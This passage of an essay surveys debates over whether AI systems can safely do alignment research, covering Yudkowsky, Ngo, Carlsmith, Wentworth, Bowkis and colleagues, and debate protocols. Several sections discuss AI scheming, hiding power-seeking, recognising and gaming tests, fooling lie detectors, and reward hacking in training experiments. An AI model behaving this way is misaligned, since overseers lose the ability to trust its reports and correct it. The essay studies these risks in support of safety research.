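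Yudkowsky makes a partial exception for mathematics. An AI might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory, by memorising vast numbers of shallow patterns and searching very deeply through them, without ever understanding mathematics as well as humans do. He said that if a machine-checkable proof of some theorem would save the world, he would immediately make finding that proof the main line of research.

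Science is harder to do this way. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. A scientist also forms hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist has to model that world. Designing an experiment means searching for a set-up that will have particular effects, which is the kind of search Yudkowsky worries about. An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run wouldn't have to design experiments. Yudkowsky agreed that such an AI would probably be safer, but couldn't think of a pivotal act that needed only this kind of analysis.

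In the lie-detector project, training and scoring the probe are closer to mathematics. Finding out what the probe responds to requires hypotheses and new experiments, so on Yudkowsky's account it takes the more dangerous kind of thinking.

But a system can't apply a search method to a subject it knows nothing about. A chess program also considers possible moves, predicts what they lead to and scores the results, but it can't deceive anyone because it lacks a detailed understanding of people. How dangerous a research AI would be therefore depends on how much it has to know and how easily it can apply its methods to other subjects. Yudkowsky did allow for an AI that could reason about causes in only one preprogrammed area, but he again objected that he didn't see how it would save the world.

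### Ngo's case for less dangerous researchers

Ngo wrote up his own view later that month, and he and Yudkowsky debated it in the margins. He began by arguing that AI had met one grand challenge after another with far less generality than people had expected. People once considered chess the pinnacle of human reasoning, but the program that mastered it was useless for practically everything else. Go needed more flexible learning methods, but the resulting systems could still only play Go. The same was true of StarCraft and Dota, two complex video games, and of predicting the shapes of proteins. Ngo expected this pattern to continue until AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

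Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine" with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, before the world ended. He was less comfortable with the idea of one designing tiny machines that protein-built factories could make. So even a major success in mathematics wouldn't show which of them was right. The games are also easier than alignment research in that they have fixed rules and a clear winner.

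Ngo next argued that memorising patterns and being intelligent lie on a continuous spectrum. To memorise more and more patterns, a system has to start understanding them in abstract terms and using some parts to infer others. If the patterns come from the real world, it gradually builds a model of that world. Ngo thought this fitted the success of language models better than a sharp division between shallow and deep, though he admitted he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared. Yudkowsky accepted that there could be a spectrum, but he doubted that systems built exactly like GPT could go far enough along it to match human depth, just as earlier designs had struggled with patterns that GPT could learn.

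The obvious evidence for a sharp division is that humans have gone to the moon and chimpanzees haven't. But Ngo pointed out that their brains are very similar and that humans evolved from their common ancestor quite quickly, so a major change in how the brain thinks seems unlikely. He suggested that chimps have a good deal of general intelligence but that evolution never directed it towards skills such as technology, mainly because chimps had no culture in which knowledge accumulated. Developers train AIs on human culture from the start, so AIs shouldn't suddenly gain from it as humans did. If he is right, an intelligent system doesn't automatically become good at every task it attempts. Beth Barnes, another researcher, objected that predicting the world and influencing it might have much more in common than living among chimps and doing science.

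Ngo also thought humans were a misleading guide to what a research AI would want. Human ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment and often gained from power over others. Their genes could pass on only a little knowledge, so each person had to learn about the world afresh, which favoured general learning ability. Training a neural network on scientific problems puts much less pressure on it to seek power. Yudkowsky agreed about most of these differences but said removing five reasons for things to go wrong doesn't help much if two harder ones remain.

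An AI could also have some of the necessary abilities and lack others. Ngo imagined training an AI on experiments that last a few hours or days. It might reason very well for that long but forget what it was doing if someone ran it for a month, because nothing in its training had rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can exceed the limits of its training. By his recollection, developers trained the language model Transformer-XL on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words), and it could handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase, but Yudkowsky said that after seeing one, he wouldn't be surprised by a hundredfold increase either.

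Yudkowsky and Ngo could each attribute the other's view to ignorance. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what abilities have in common will imagine that they are easier to separate than they are. Ngo replied that ignorance can also cause the opposite mistake, since people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. People therefore have to build and test systems to find out which abilities can be separated.

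But when Shah's summary described Ngo as proposing "narrow AI", Ngo asked for a different term, because he meant any system with less intelligence and drive than it would take to destroy the world, including fairly general ones that only answer questions. He pointed out that humans are generally intelligent, yet no single human can destroy the world. So even if Ngo is right, a plan to use only narrow tools could fail, because the best research AI might be general but not very inclined to pursue its own goals. Shah wished the two had spent more time on whether narrow AI could do better alignment research than people, which he considered a major crux.

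Ngo and Yudkowsky also never agreed on how to test Yudkowsky's theory. Yudkowsky said that learning to see the same search in many different places probably takes practice, as mathematics does. He said that people he had talked out of one design for a safe AI kept inventing more complicated ones, like designers of perpetual motion machines. Ngo answered that he couldn't tell whether the theory was precise enough to predict anything. The financier George Soros could also claim that all sorts of events confirm his theory of "reflexivity". Ngo would have preferred a full explanation or, failing that, an impressive prediction made in advance. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong standard for an idea that works more like mathematics than like a theory of gravity. He also left Ngo with little to check by declining, perhaps responsibly, to list the abilities that GPT-like systems lacked, since a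 correct list might help someone build AGI.

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their position in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its chapter on current alignment work, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", discusses whether people could simply direct AI to solve the problem, according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 11*. In a passage from the online supplement, quoted in the review *IABIED: Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, they write that when people try to solve alignment directly, the solutions they discuss tend to require a much better understanding of intelligence and how to craft it. Scientists have made little progress on this in seventy years, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that only very smart AIs could manage it. The reviewer thinks the book still reflects MIRI's older way of thinking about AI. If researchers can make an AI safe enough without a full theory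 of intelligence, the slow progress on that theory is weak evidence of how smart an AI must be to do alignment research.

### Whether people would recognise a solution

Even a harmless AI with the right answer wouldn't help if people couldn't tell it was right. Yudkowsky cites his unsettled dispute with Christiano as evidence of this problem. He expects AIs to be harder to judge than either of them, and compares AIs to aliens who might be lying.

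Carlsmith notes that plans to solve alignment without AI have the same problem. Human researchers must evaluate their own work, so anyone who thinks humans could solve alignment alone must think humans can recognise a solution. Evaluation is easier for human researchers, though, because they usually have good reason to think their colleagues are trying to help.

The disagreement with Christiano was also largely about how future AIs would behave, which nobody could check at the time, so it is weaker evidence about a claim such as "this training method makes the model lie less often". Carlsmith adds that alignment is a young field and that some of its disputes may fade with more research. If they don't, the people who make the important decisions could easily stay wrong even when there is plenty of good research.

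*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that without a mature science of AI, it would be prohibitively hard to build a bureaucracy that reliably tells real solutions from fake ones. A few experts might recognise the right answer, but a company or government would still have to know which experts to believe.

Having an AI imitate a trusted researcher may not spare people from judging its work. In an exchange about using AIs for "our AI alignment homework", Yudkowsky considered an AI playing someone as intelligent as himself for a thousand years' worth of thinking. He said the proposal fails at the first step if it is hard to get trustworthy work out of such an actor. The person he was arguing with agreed that the humans who started the process couldn't control these AIs by restricting their options. Developers can test an imitation against the researcher's known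 work, but nobody knows what the real researcher would conclude after a thousand years.

### The client who doesn't know what to ask for

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that an honest, competent expert can still fail a client who doesn't understand the job. He begins with a comedy video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks people who hand alignment over to an AI will be in the client's position, and will probably be very ignorant clients.

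In Wentworth's example, a company asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. The model produces whatever text would likely follow that question on the internet. A researcher examines the model's internals and reports, correctly, that it is only predicting text and isn't trying to deceive anyone. The researcher's boss decides they can trust the answer. Nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether the action is a good idea. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler but of the same kind.

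Engineers usually see what goes wrong and fix it, but that doesn't work if the developer can't tell that anything has gone wrong. Making the AI more expert or more honest doesn't solve the problem either. A developer who can't recognise expert thinking about alignment can't reliably reward an AI for it, just as someone with no taste in design can't reliably hire a great designer.

Better software could prevent some misunderstandings. Wentworth tells a story about pilots, he thinks of the B-52 bomber, who kept retracting the landing gear by mistake because its lever looked just like the one beside it. The mistakes stopped when someone attached a little rubber wheel to the landing gear lever. But the designer of such a fix has to know which mistakes to expect. He therefore advises people who hope to outsource alignment to learn more about it themselves, especially about the difficult problems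 of AIs much smarter than people. Even a little more knowledge should help them catch a few more errors.

In a review published with the essay, the reviewer says Wentworth doesn't fully engage with the main reason for optimism, which is that checking an idea is generally easier than inventing it. Otherwise, someone who solved alignment would be no more likely to convince people than someone who got it wrong. The reviewer thinks a cautious developer could get some value from outsourcing by moving one step at a time and spending a long time on each proposal, but a reckless developer could ask its AI for advice and get a reckless plan.

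Medicine partly supports the reviewer's view, since patients benefit from doctors whose reasoning they couldn't reproduce. But patients choose those doctors with the help of medical schools and licensing boards, and alignment has nothing comparable. Wentworth's argument is weak for a task such as writing code to record a model's activations, because the client can run the code and check the output. It is much stronger for deciding which tasks would together make an AI safe. Breaking alignment into narrow tasks leaves that decision to the client, who may be the person least able to make it.

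### No safe rehearsal

Even if the client does understand the problem, nobody can safely run the most important test, which is to give a superintelligence a real chance to take over the world and see whether it does. Researchers can only test systems that can't take over, including ones that wrongly believe they can, and hope that the results hold for a system that can.

Carlsmith agrees that this test is off limits but thinks the argument isn't enough by itself. People often predict what will happen in situations they haven't observed. Before handing his acquaintance Bob a butcher's knife, for example, he can be quite confident that Bob won't stab him with it. Someone who thinks AIs are different has to explain why a chance to take over would change an AI's behaviour so much that evidence from other situations stops being useful.

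There are some reasons to think that a first opportunity to seize power would be an important change in an AI's situation. Carlsmith has a great deal of evidence about how Bob behaves around knives, because Bob and billions of other people have been around them all their lives. Nobody has comparable evidence about an AI that gets its first opportunity to seize power. A clever enough AI could also recognise tests and behave well in them, or perhaps alter its internal workings to mislead researchers who examine them. Carlsmith takes this possibility of deception seriously and calls it one key reason someone might think the opportunity is an important change. He expects research on weaker systems to help people detect such deception.

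Carlsmith is less convinced by the claim that a superintelligence could take over as soon as it existed, before anyone could study it. Containing one would be much easier if people only examined its internals, without asking it to do anything. They could then look for problems that weaker systems didn't have. Critics reply that finding a problem doesn't fix it, and that developers who keep changing a system until it passes their test may only have taught it to hide the problem. Carlsmith agrees that this can happen, but thinks it depends on how they use the test. Training an AI to satisfy a lie detector directly rewards it for fooling the detector, while using the detector only to check the finished AI puts much less pressure on it to do so.

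This is easier for an alignment MVP than for a superintelligence. An MVP is much less powerful, so people may be able to use it without ever giving it a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky would answer that an AI good enough to do the research is already powerful enough to find such a chance.

### Whether science implies scheming

Carlsmith has met people who hold a stronger view, which he labels "If science then scheming". On this view, any AI that matches top human scientists at serious science will scheme unless its developers prevent it. If that were true, developers couldn't count on the first AIs that are good at research to be honest.

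Carlsmith reconstructs one argument for this view in two steps. First, an AI that does science at this level must be able to plan, must have long-term goals about how the world turns out, and must understand its own situation, including that it is an AI in training. Second, any AI with these traits will scheme by default, because gaining power will help it reach its goals and it will know that it has to hide its pursuit of power from its developers.

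Another argument is that once an AI thinks well enough to do serious science, it will start to reflect on what it really wants, find that it doesn't want what humans want, and decide to disempower them.

Carlsmith doubts that research needs all these abilities in one system. Alignment research has a long-term goal, but an AI can contribute to it without sharing that goal. Developers could reward the AI for doing well on a short task, such as proposing an experiment that a reviewer finds sensible, and never for what happens afterwards. They could also divide the work so that no system has every ability scheming requires. And he isn't sure that an AI needs to know much about its own situation to study, say, which parts of a network produce a certain answer.

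These replies work better for some abilities than for others. Planning is the hardest to remove because, as Yudkowsky says, designing experiments is a form of planning. Long-term goals look much easier to do without, since an AI can plan an experiment for this afternoon without caring about what happens next year. Self-knowledge is somewhere in between. Ngo thought an AI was unlikely to start modelling itself unless its training pushed it in that direction, while Yudkowsky thought it could easily happen if self-modelling were even slightly useful. It would be useful for an AI that studies how models deceive their trainers to notice that those models are like itself.

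Carlsmith concedes that alignment research involves more dangerous subjects than most sciences, including human psychology, game theory and computer security. But developers already train their leading models on text from the internet, which covers all of these subjects and the debate about alignment, so keeping an AI ignorant of them would require a very different kind of training. He thinks having AIs work on these subjects is worth the extra risk.

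The argument from reflection is also incomplete. An AI could be excellent at questioning hypotheses about proteins and never question its own aims. If it did question them, it might decide that it wanted to stay honest. The argument needs a further reason to expect most AIs to reach a hostile conclusion, such as Yudkowsky's belief that training tends to produce goals only loosely related to the ones developers reward.

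Carlsmith points out that the claim makes strong predictions about what science people will be able to do with AIs that don't scheme. If it is true, AIs trained in the usual way should be scheming in any field where they already match the best human scientists. In 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that the models of that time were scheming, and he thought the first AIs able to automate most research might resemble them if they arrived soon. Defenders of the claim can reasonably answer that those models weren't yet doing serious science. But that answer gets weaker each time AIs do harder science without signs of scheming, unless someone says in advance what would count as serious.

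AIs that form hypotheses about the world, design experiments to test them and pursue the results for weeks would provide better evidence about this claim than proofs of hard theorems. Such proofs won't settle it, because Yudkowsky allows that a fairly shallow system might produce them. If these AIs showed no visible scheming, that would be only limited evidence against the claim, because a good schemer would hide it. Catching one scheming wouldn't confirm the claim either if much weaker models, which can't do serious science, schemed just as often after the same kind of training, since that would suggest that the training caused the scheming.

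## Whether results can be checked in parts and combined into a safety judgement

An AI can do disastrous research without scheming. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first AIs to do research have no hidden objective, which is the danger that most worries Yudkowsky. These AIs might still cheat on a test or oversell a result, and people could come to trust a dangerous successor because nobody noticed mistakes in the research. How likely that is depends on three of the engineering argument's conditions: Split, Check and Recombine.

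### A chain of safety assessments

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan that treats AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the last. Agent 0 can write code, run experiments and search for bad behaviour in other models, and people have confirmed that it isn't scheming. Many copies of it work with human researchers on ways to align Agent 1. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate based on all the evidence of how likely Agent 1 is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, Agent 1 joins the team that studies Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. The steps have to be small enough that each agent can do the research needed to align its successor.

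At first, people choose what to work on and write the assessment. Later, the agents invent ways to measure alignment and write more of the assessment, while people review the work as a funding body reviews projects it has funded.

The estimate has to be calibrated as well as low. If people put the risk at 1% for a hundred different agents, about one of them should turn out to be scheming. The risk of error also adds up along the chain of agents. If, for illustration, each assessment had an independent 2% chance of clearing a scheming agent, the chance of this happening at least once over ten agents would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A single scheming agent that was cleared could sabotage the research on every later one.

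The plan could also fail because nobody finds a way to align the next agent. People would know about that failure and could stop, whereas an undetected mistake would leave them confident that they had succeeded.

### Judging what nobody can measure

Researchers trying to make an AI more capable can train it, run a benchmark, adjust the training and try again. They can't safely measure alignment this directly, so they have to judge what proxies such as honesty tests imply about it. Bowkis and colleagues regard this judgement as one of the most important hard-to-supervise tasks in a safety assessment.

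Scientists have made bad judgements of this kind for long periods. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Physicists recovered because they kept building on their ideas and finding out which ones failed. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to test, have corrected their mistakes less well. Alignment researchers who approve a dangerous system may not get a chance to correct theirs.

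Developers also have to rely on proxies when they train the research agents. For example, they might want an agent that can design experiments to reveal whether a model is honest. They can't easily grade such designs, so they might train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that the skill carries over. If those tests don't measure honesty, the agent will have learned to predict results that don't show whether a model is honest.

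### Ten studies that share an assumption

The other task Bowkis and colleagues single out is combining the evidence. They imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent isn't scheming. Together the papers are very reassuring if they are independent, but if all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, an error in that theory could make them all wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a model is initially as likely to be scheming as not. Each study comes out favourably with probability 0.9 if the model isn't scheming and 0.3 if it is, so a favourable result multiplies the odds against scheming by 0.9/0.3 = 3. Ten independent favourable results multiply them by 3¹⁰ = 59,049, which leaves a 1/59,050 chance of scheming, or about 0.0017%.

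Now suppose there is a probability *f* that the studies share a false assumption, in which case all ten come out favourably whatever the model is like. The probability of ten favourable results becomes

- A = *f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.9¹⁰ if the model isn't scheming
- B = *f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.3¹⁰ if it is

Because the starting odds are even, the chance of scheming after ten favourable results is B/(A + B).

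| Chance of the shared flaw (*f*) | A | B | Chance of scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.349 | 0.0000059 | 0.0017% |
| 1% | 0.355 | 0.0100 | 2.7% |
| 10% | 0.414 | 0.1000 | 19% |

A 1% doubt about a single assumption raises the estimated risk by a factor of more than 1,500. With a 10% doubt, the ten studies provide weaker evidence against scheming than two independent studies, which would leave a 10% chance of scheming.

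If twenty studies of the same kind all come out favourably, the chance that the model is scheming rises to 32%, assuming a 10% chance that the studies share a flaw. Even a model that isn't scheming should fail one sound study in ten, so twenty passes in a row suggest that something is wrong with the studies. With nine favourable results and one unfavourable one, the chance of scheming is only about 0.04%, because in this example a shared flaw would have made all ten favourable. Real flaws are seldom so uniform, and one might affect only seven of the ten studies. But the example suggests that a team with ten favourable results should usually test what the studies have in common before running an eleventh.

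The team first has to work out what the studies have in common. The agents that wrote them may share weights and training data, the human reviewers may share biases, and all of them may share methods. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two seem related. These links can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that relied on it being unable to do so fails at the same time.

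An agent could simplify the problem by picking out the few papers that matter most, but then people would have to trust its choice. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes draw a network showing which claims depend on which, and calculate the overall probability from it. The calculation accounts only for dependencies that somebody has thought of.

### Why AI researchers' mistakes may be harder to find

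Human research has all these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why they could be worse when AIs do the work.

Developers train AIs to produce research that human reviewers approve of. If the reviewers catch every arithmetic error but few unjustified conclusions, training will remove the arithmetic errors but leave most of the unjustified conclusions. The papers will look cleaner, and the mistakes that remain will be the ones people are worst at noticing.

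AIs may also make mistakes that no person would. A research agent might save a secret test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model taking the test could see the name, and a reviewer might not think to look for that. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so an agent could give a test away in places no reviewer would check.

Different AIs tend to get the same items wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, when independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten judges, which were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families, prompts or training runs didn't get rid of the shared errors. Human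 reviewers may or may not share fewer mistakes, but physicists' belief in the aether suggests that they can share large ones for a long time.

AIs can also produce more research than people can read. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, told groups of AI agents to make progress in several areas of optimisation theory and physical science, without giving them any ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and proofs that the researchers think would take them months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. For a safety assessment, though, more papers mean more possible connections between them and more pressure to review each one quickly.

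Finally, a method for aligning superintelligence might depend on concepts that people can't understand at all. If so, they couldn't find any mistakes in it, however long they looked.

Bowkis and colleagues support these reasons with argument and haven't measured how much any of them matters in alignment research. AI work is also easier to review in some ways, because people can record everything an agent does, run it again, and have other AIs look for its mistakes. Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems caught 93. Using several reviewers helped a great deal in finding errors, but their agreement that a paper is sound is much weaker evidence, because AI judges are often wrong together.

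All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Training an agent to satisfy such reviewers would do little to discourage omissions. The study didn't count false alarms, and real papers may contain a different mix of errors.

### Splitting a judgement into smaller ones

A person might be able to judge a safety assessment in pieces even if it is too hard to judge as a whole. Researchers have proposed several ways to organise this.

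In *amplification*, a person splits a question into smaller ones, gives them to copies of an AI, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new AI to give the combined answer directly. The person repeats the process with copies of the new AI, which can handle harder pieces. Developers hope the AI will become much more capable while each step remains one that a person could take.

*Recursive reward modelling* uses AI assistants to improve the scores that developers use to train AI. Developers might first train assistants for tasks that people can score, such as checking the statistics in a paper or finding studies that contradict it. People then use those assistants to score harder work, and developers train the next AI on those scores.

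In *debate*, two opposing AIs keep narrowing their dispute until a human judge can settle it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that proposes a large change to a program. Its opponent says one function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to a library the function uses, and then to which version of the library the company has installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

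All these methods need work that can be divided into pieces that somebody can do without knowing the whole. The research organisation Ought tested this with people in late 2018, and *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes the results. Programmers worked on mathematical puzzles that would take one person 20 to 90 minutes. Each had ten minutes before passing the notes and code to somebody who hadn't seen the problem. Over 48 hours of work, 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. In the longest relay, a mistake in one line of code remained through to the last of 41 players, none of whom had time to understand the program well enough to find it.

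The players averaged 72 minutes per puzzle (48 hours over 40 puzzles), so some relays may have run out of time. The players were also new to this way of working, and Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays of inexperienced people are probably less efficient. One participant recalled making the most progress when a previous player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On other puzzles, reading the notes took the whole ten minutes. Finding a bug was hard to divide among players because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

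AIs can read ten pages of notes in seconds, so the time limit wouldn't affect them in the same way. But *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a review of ways to combine human and AI judgement, still describes which tasks can be usefully split as an open question. In a safety assessment, one piece might be to decide how relevant an experiment on a small model is to whether the next agent is scheming. Experts could disagree about that almost as much as about the whole assessment. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting is worthwhile as long as each piece is easier to judge than the original question, but nobody knows how often the pieces are easier to judge in alignment research.

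### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate has a further problem when an argument is too long to check and neither debater knows where it goes wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions in front of human judges. They found many ways for a dishonest debater to win and blocked several. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and later claim that it meant whatever was convenient. Their remedy for AI debaters is to save a copy of the AI when it makes a statement, so that its opponent can question the copy later.

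They couldn't fix a problem they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater supports a false answer with a series of claims that each sound reasonable and have about an even chance of being true. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a thousand. The honest debater can be almost sure that at least one is false, but can't say which.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. Mathematicians can prove that it has smaller factors without finding any. A dishonest debater argues that it has none below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but anyone who could always tell which one to challenge would be able to factor the number. A judge might see through this trick, since factoring is known to be hard. But in the physics debates, Barnes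 and Christiano could find no reliable difference between obfuscated arguments and honest ones. Honest arguments were also long, and in some of them a judge had to be at least 99% sure about a single small step before favouring the honest side.

They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few. They thought amplification had the same weakness. They also pointed out that experts can often be justifiably 90% confident of something without being able to write an argument for it that a layperson could check. This matters for conceptual research, where much of the expertise may consist of such judgement.

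Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules of debate so that obfuscation no longer helps the prover. The prover, one of two AIs, splits its claim into smaller ones, and the other AI, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover must then pick a probability that it thinks is wrong, say whether it is too high or too low, and debate that claim. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that it can't find the flaw itself, the estimator can give all the claims low probabilities, and the prover won't be able to show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

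They prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. The drawback is that some correct arguments are lost, because an honest prover can be sure of winning only with a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. Stability is a sensible requirement for arguments built from rough human judgements, and rejecting a good argument for safety is better than accepting a bad one. But a system could be safe and still have no acceptable argument for its safety.

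The main theorem in an early version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three co-authors later found the error and fixed it. Proofs are among the easiest research to check, yet these experts missed the error before releasing the paper. They could correct it afterwards because nothing dangerous depended on the theorem in the meantime.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on these rules. Suppose an AI called Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim, and everyone has agreed to go by the majority. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Her opponent Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her. If he does this ten times, his chance of finding no error is at most 6%.

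If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake could reverse the result, so Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses. The rules avoid even more checking when the papers themselves need splitting into smaller claims. If each claim is split into 99 smaller ones, five levels of splitting produce about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of choosing correctly at each level, about 3,000 debates give him a 95% chance of exposing a lie. Li and colleagues prove that no rules can do much better if people contribute only yes-or-no answers to separate questions.

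Their method assumes that everyone agrees beforehand how the answers combine, but people don't know how the results of the ten studies of scheming combine. If somebody names the shared assumption, it can be debated like any other claim. Otherwise, Bob can check all ten studies, find that Alice reported each one correctly, and still accept a false conclusion. A few months before these rules appeared, Bowkis and colleagues objected that existing methods can't combine correlated probabilities, and their objection still largely applies. Geoffrey Irving, one of those colleagues, helped to invent debate in 2018 and worked on the prover-estimator version.

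### Debates with human and AI judges

These theorems concern ideal debaters and judges who answer small questions correctly. Experiments with real ones have had mixed results.

The clearest recent test with people is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026). Human judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar topic in technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the subject. After reading a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the judges chose correctly 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. When a single AI argued for one answer, they did no better than before. Groups that combined their votes with different weights did best, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

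So debate helped, but individual judges still got more than four in ten wrong, when guessing would have got half wrong. They were amateurs reading arguments of at most 100 words a turn, so experts with more time might do much better. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

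Part of the reason may be which model does the criticising. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong AI answered programming problems and visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judged whether the answer was right. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might give an input on which a program fails, and the judge could work through it. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Further rounds after the first critique added almost nothing.

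Debate can also affect what an AI learns. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems using marks from a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers, so its marks rose while its accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge.

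In early runs, the critic also learned to cheat by writing longer and longer criticisms, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also limited how well the critic could explain a real mistake. They could detect the cheating because they had the right answers to compare with, whereas a team training an AI to write safety assessments would have only the judge's scores.

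The debates in these experiments were about facts, code, puzzles and mathematics, where the researchers knew the answers. Elasky and colleagues say their findings are still untested on less clear-cut subjects. The experiments support using critics now, especially good ones whose claims a judge can check. They give much less reason to rely on debate to decide how relevant an experiment is, or how much an assumption matters.

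### Whether expert-level work is easier to judge

Carlsmith requires less of these methods than the most worried critics do, because an alignment MVP only has to match the best human experts. He thinks work at that level is substantially easier to judge than superhuman research.

This answers one of the five reasons well, since top experts can presumably follow expert-level arguments. The other four still apply, because an AI of exactly human ability can make strange mistakes, have copies that make the same mistakes, write more than anyone can read, and learn which errors its reviewers overlook.

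The last of these also complicates the distinction Carlsmith relies on between accidental and deliberate mistakes. A manager's checks might catch the bugs that an honest employee leaves by accident but miss those that a dishonest one has hidden. Carlsmith suggests that such checks could be enough if the manager has good reason to think the employee is honest. But training on approval can produce accidental mistakes that are as hard to find as deliberate ones, because it removes the mistakes that reviewers notice. Knowing that an AI isn't scheming would then be less reassuring than knowing the same about a colleague. How much less depends on how hard developers train on the reviewers' verdicts, and whether they also have the results checked by reviewers whose verdicts aren't used in training.

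Carlsmith is also somewhat reassured that other research has the same difficulty. AIs that flatter their managers and cheat on tests will write bad code and bad plans for building more powerful AI, which should slow that work. Alignment researchers could also use what companies learn from trying to automate other work that is hard to score.

He admits that the comparison has limits. A company can retry a training run that failed because of an AI's bad advice, but it may not get a second chance after a flawed safety assessment. Companies might also avoid the difficulty by training AIs on tasks with clear scores until their general ability carries over to everything else. That could produce much more powerful AIs, with a greater risk of scheming, before anyone had learned to judge their research.

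### Tests of checking and combining

Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments in which somebody knows the right answer but the people or AIs being tested don't. Researchers could use problems that experts can judge but non-experts can't, or research completed after the model's training cutoff.

One proposal is to test whether agents can forecast events that depend on one another. An agent might estimate the chance that a storm will close each of ten nearby airports, and the chance that it will close all ten. If it estimates 10% for each and multiplies these to get one in ten billion, it has ignored that one storm could close them all. An agent that regularly makes this mistake shouldn't combine evidence for a safety assessment. Good forecasts would show that it can allow for connections in familiar subjects, but it might still miss an assumption that all alignment research shares.

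Researchers could also give agents the notes, code and meeting records from a finished project up to some point and compare how they continue it with what the human team did. This would test the agents' judgement about which directions are worth pursuing, another task that Bowkis and colleagues consider hard to supervise. Agents that consistently went wrong at the same stage would show where people were still needed. If they did as well as the humans, that would support giving them similar projects, though finished projects are usually ones that succeeded.

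A team could find out which kinds of training carry over by training agents on several easier tasks and seeing which produced the best results on finished research. If success at predicting the results of experiments reliably went with success at designing them, for example, developers would have a reason to use one as evidence of the other. But if the relationship varied between projects, a good score on the easier task would be weak evidence about work that nobody can grade.

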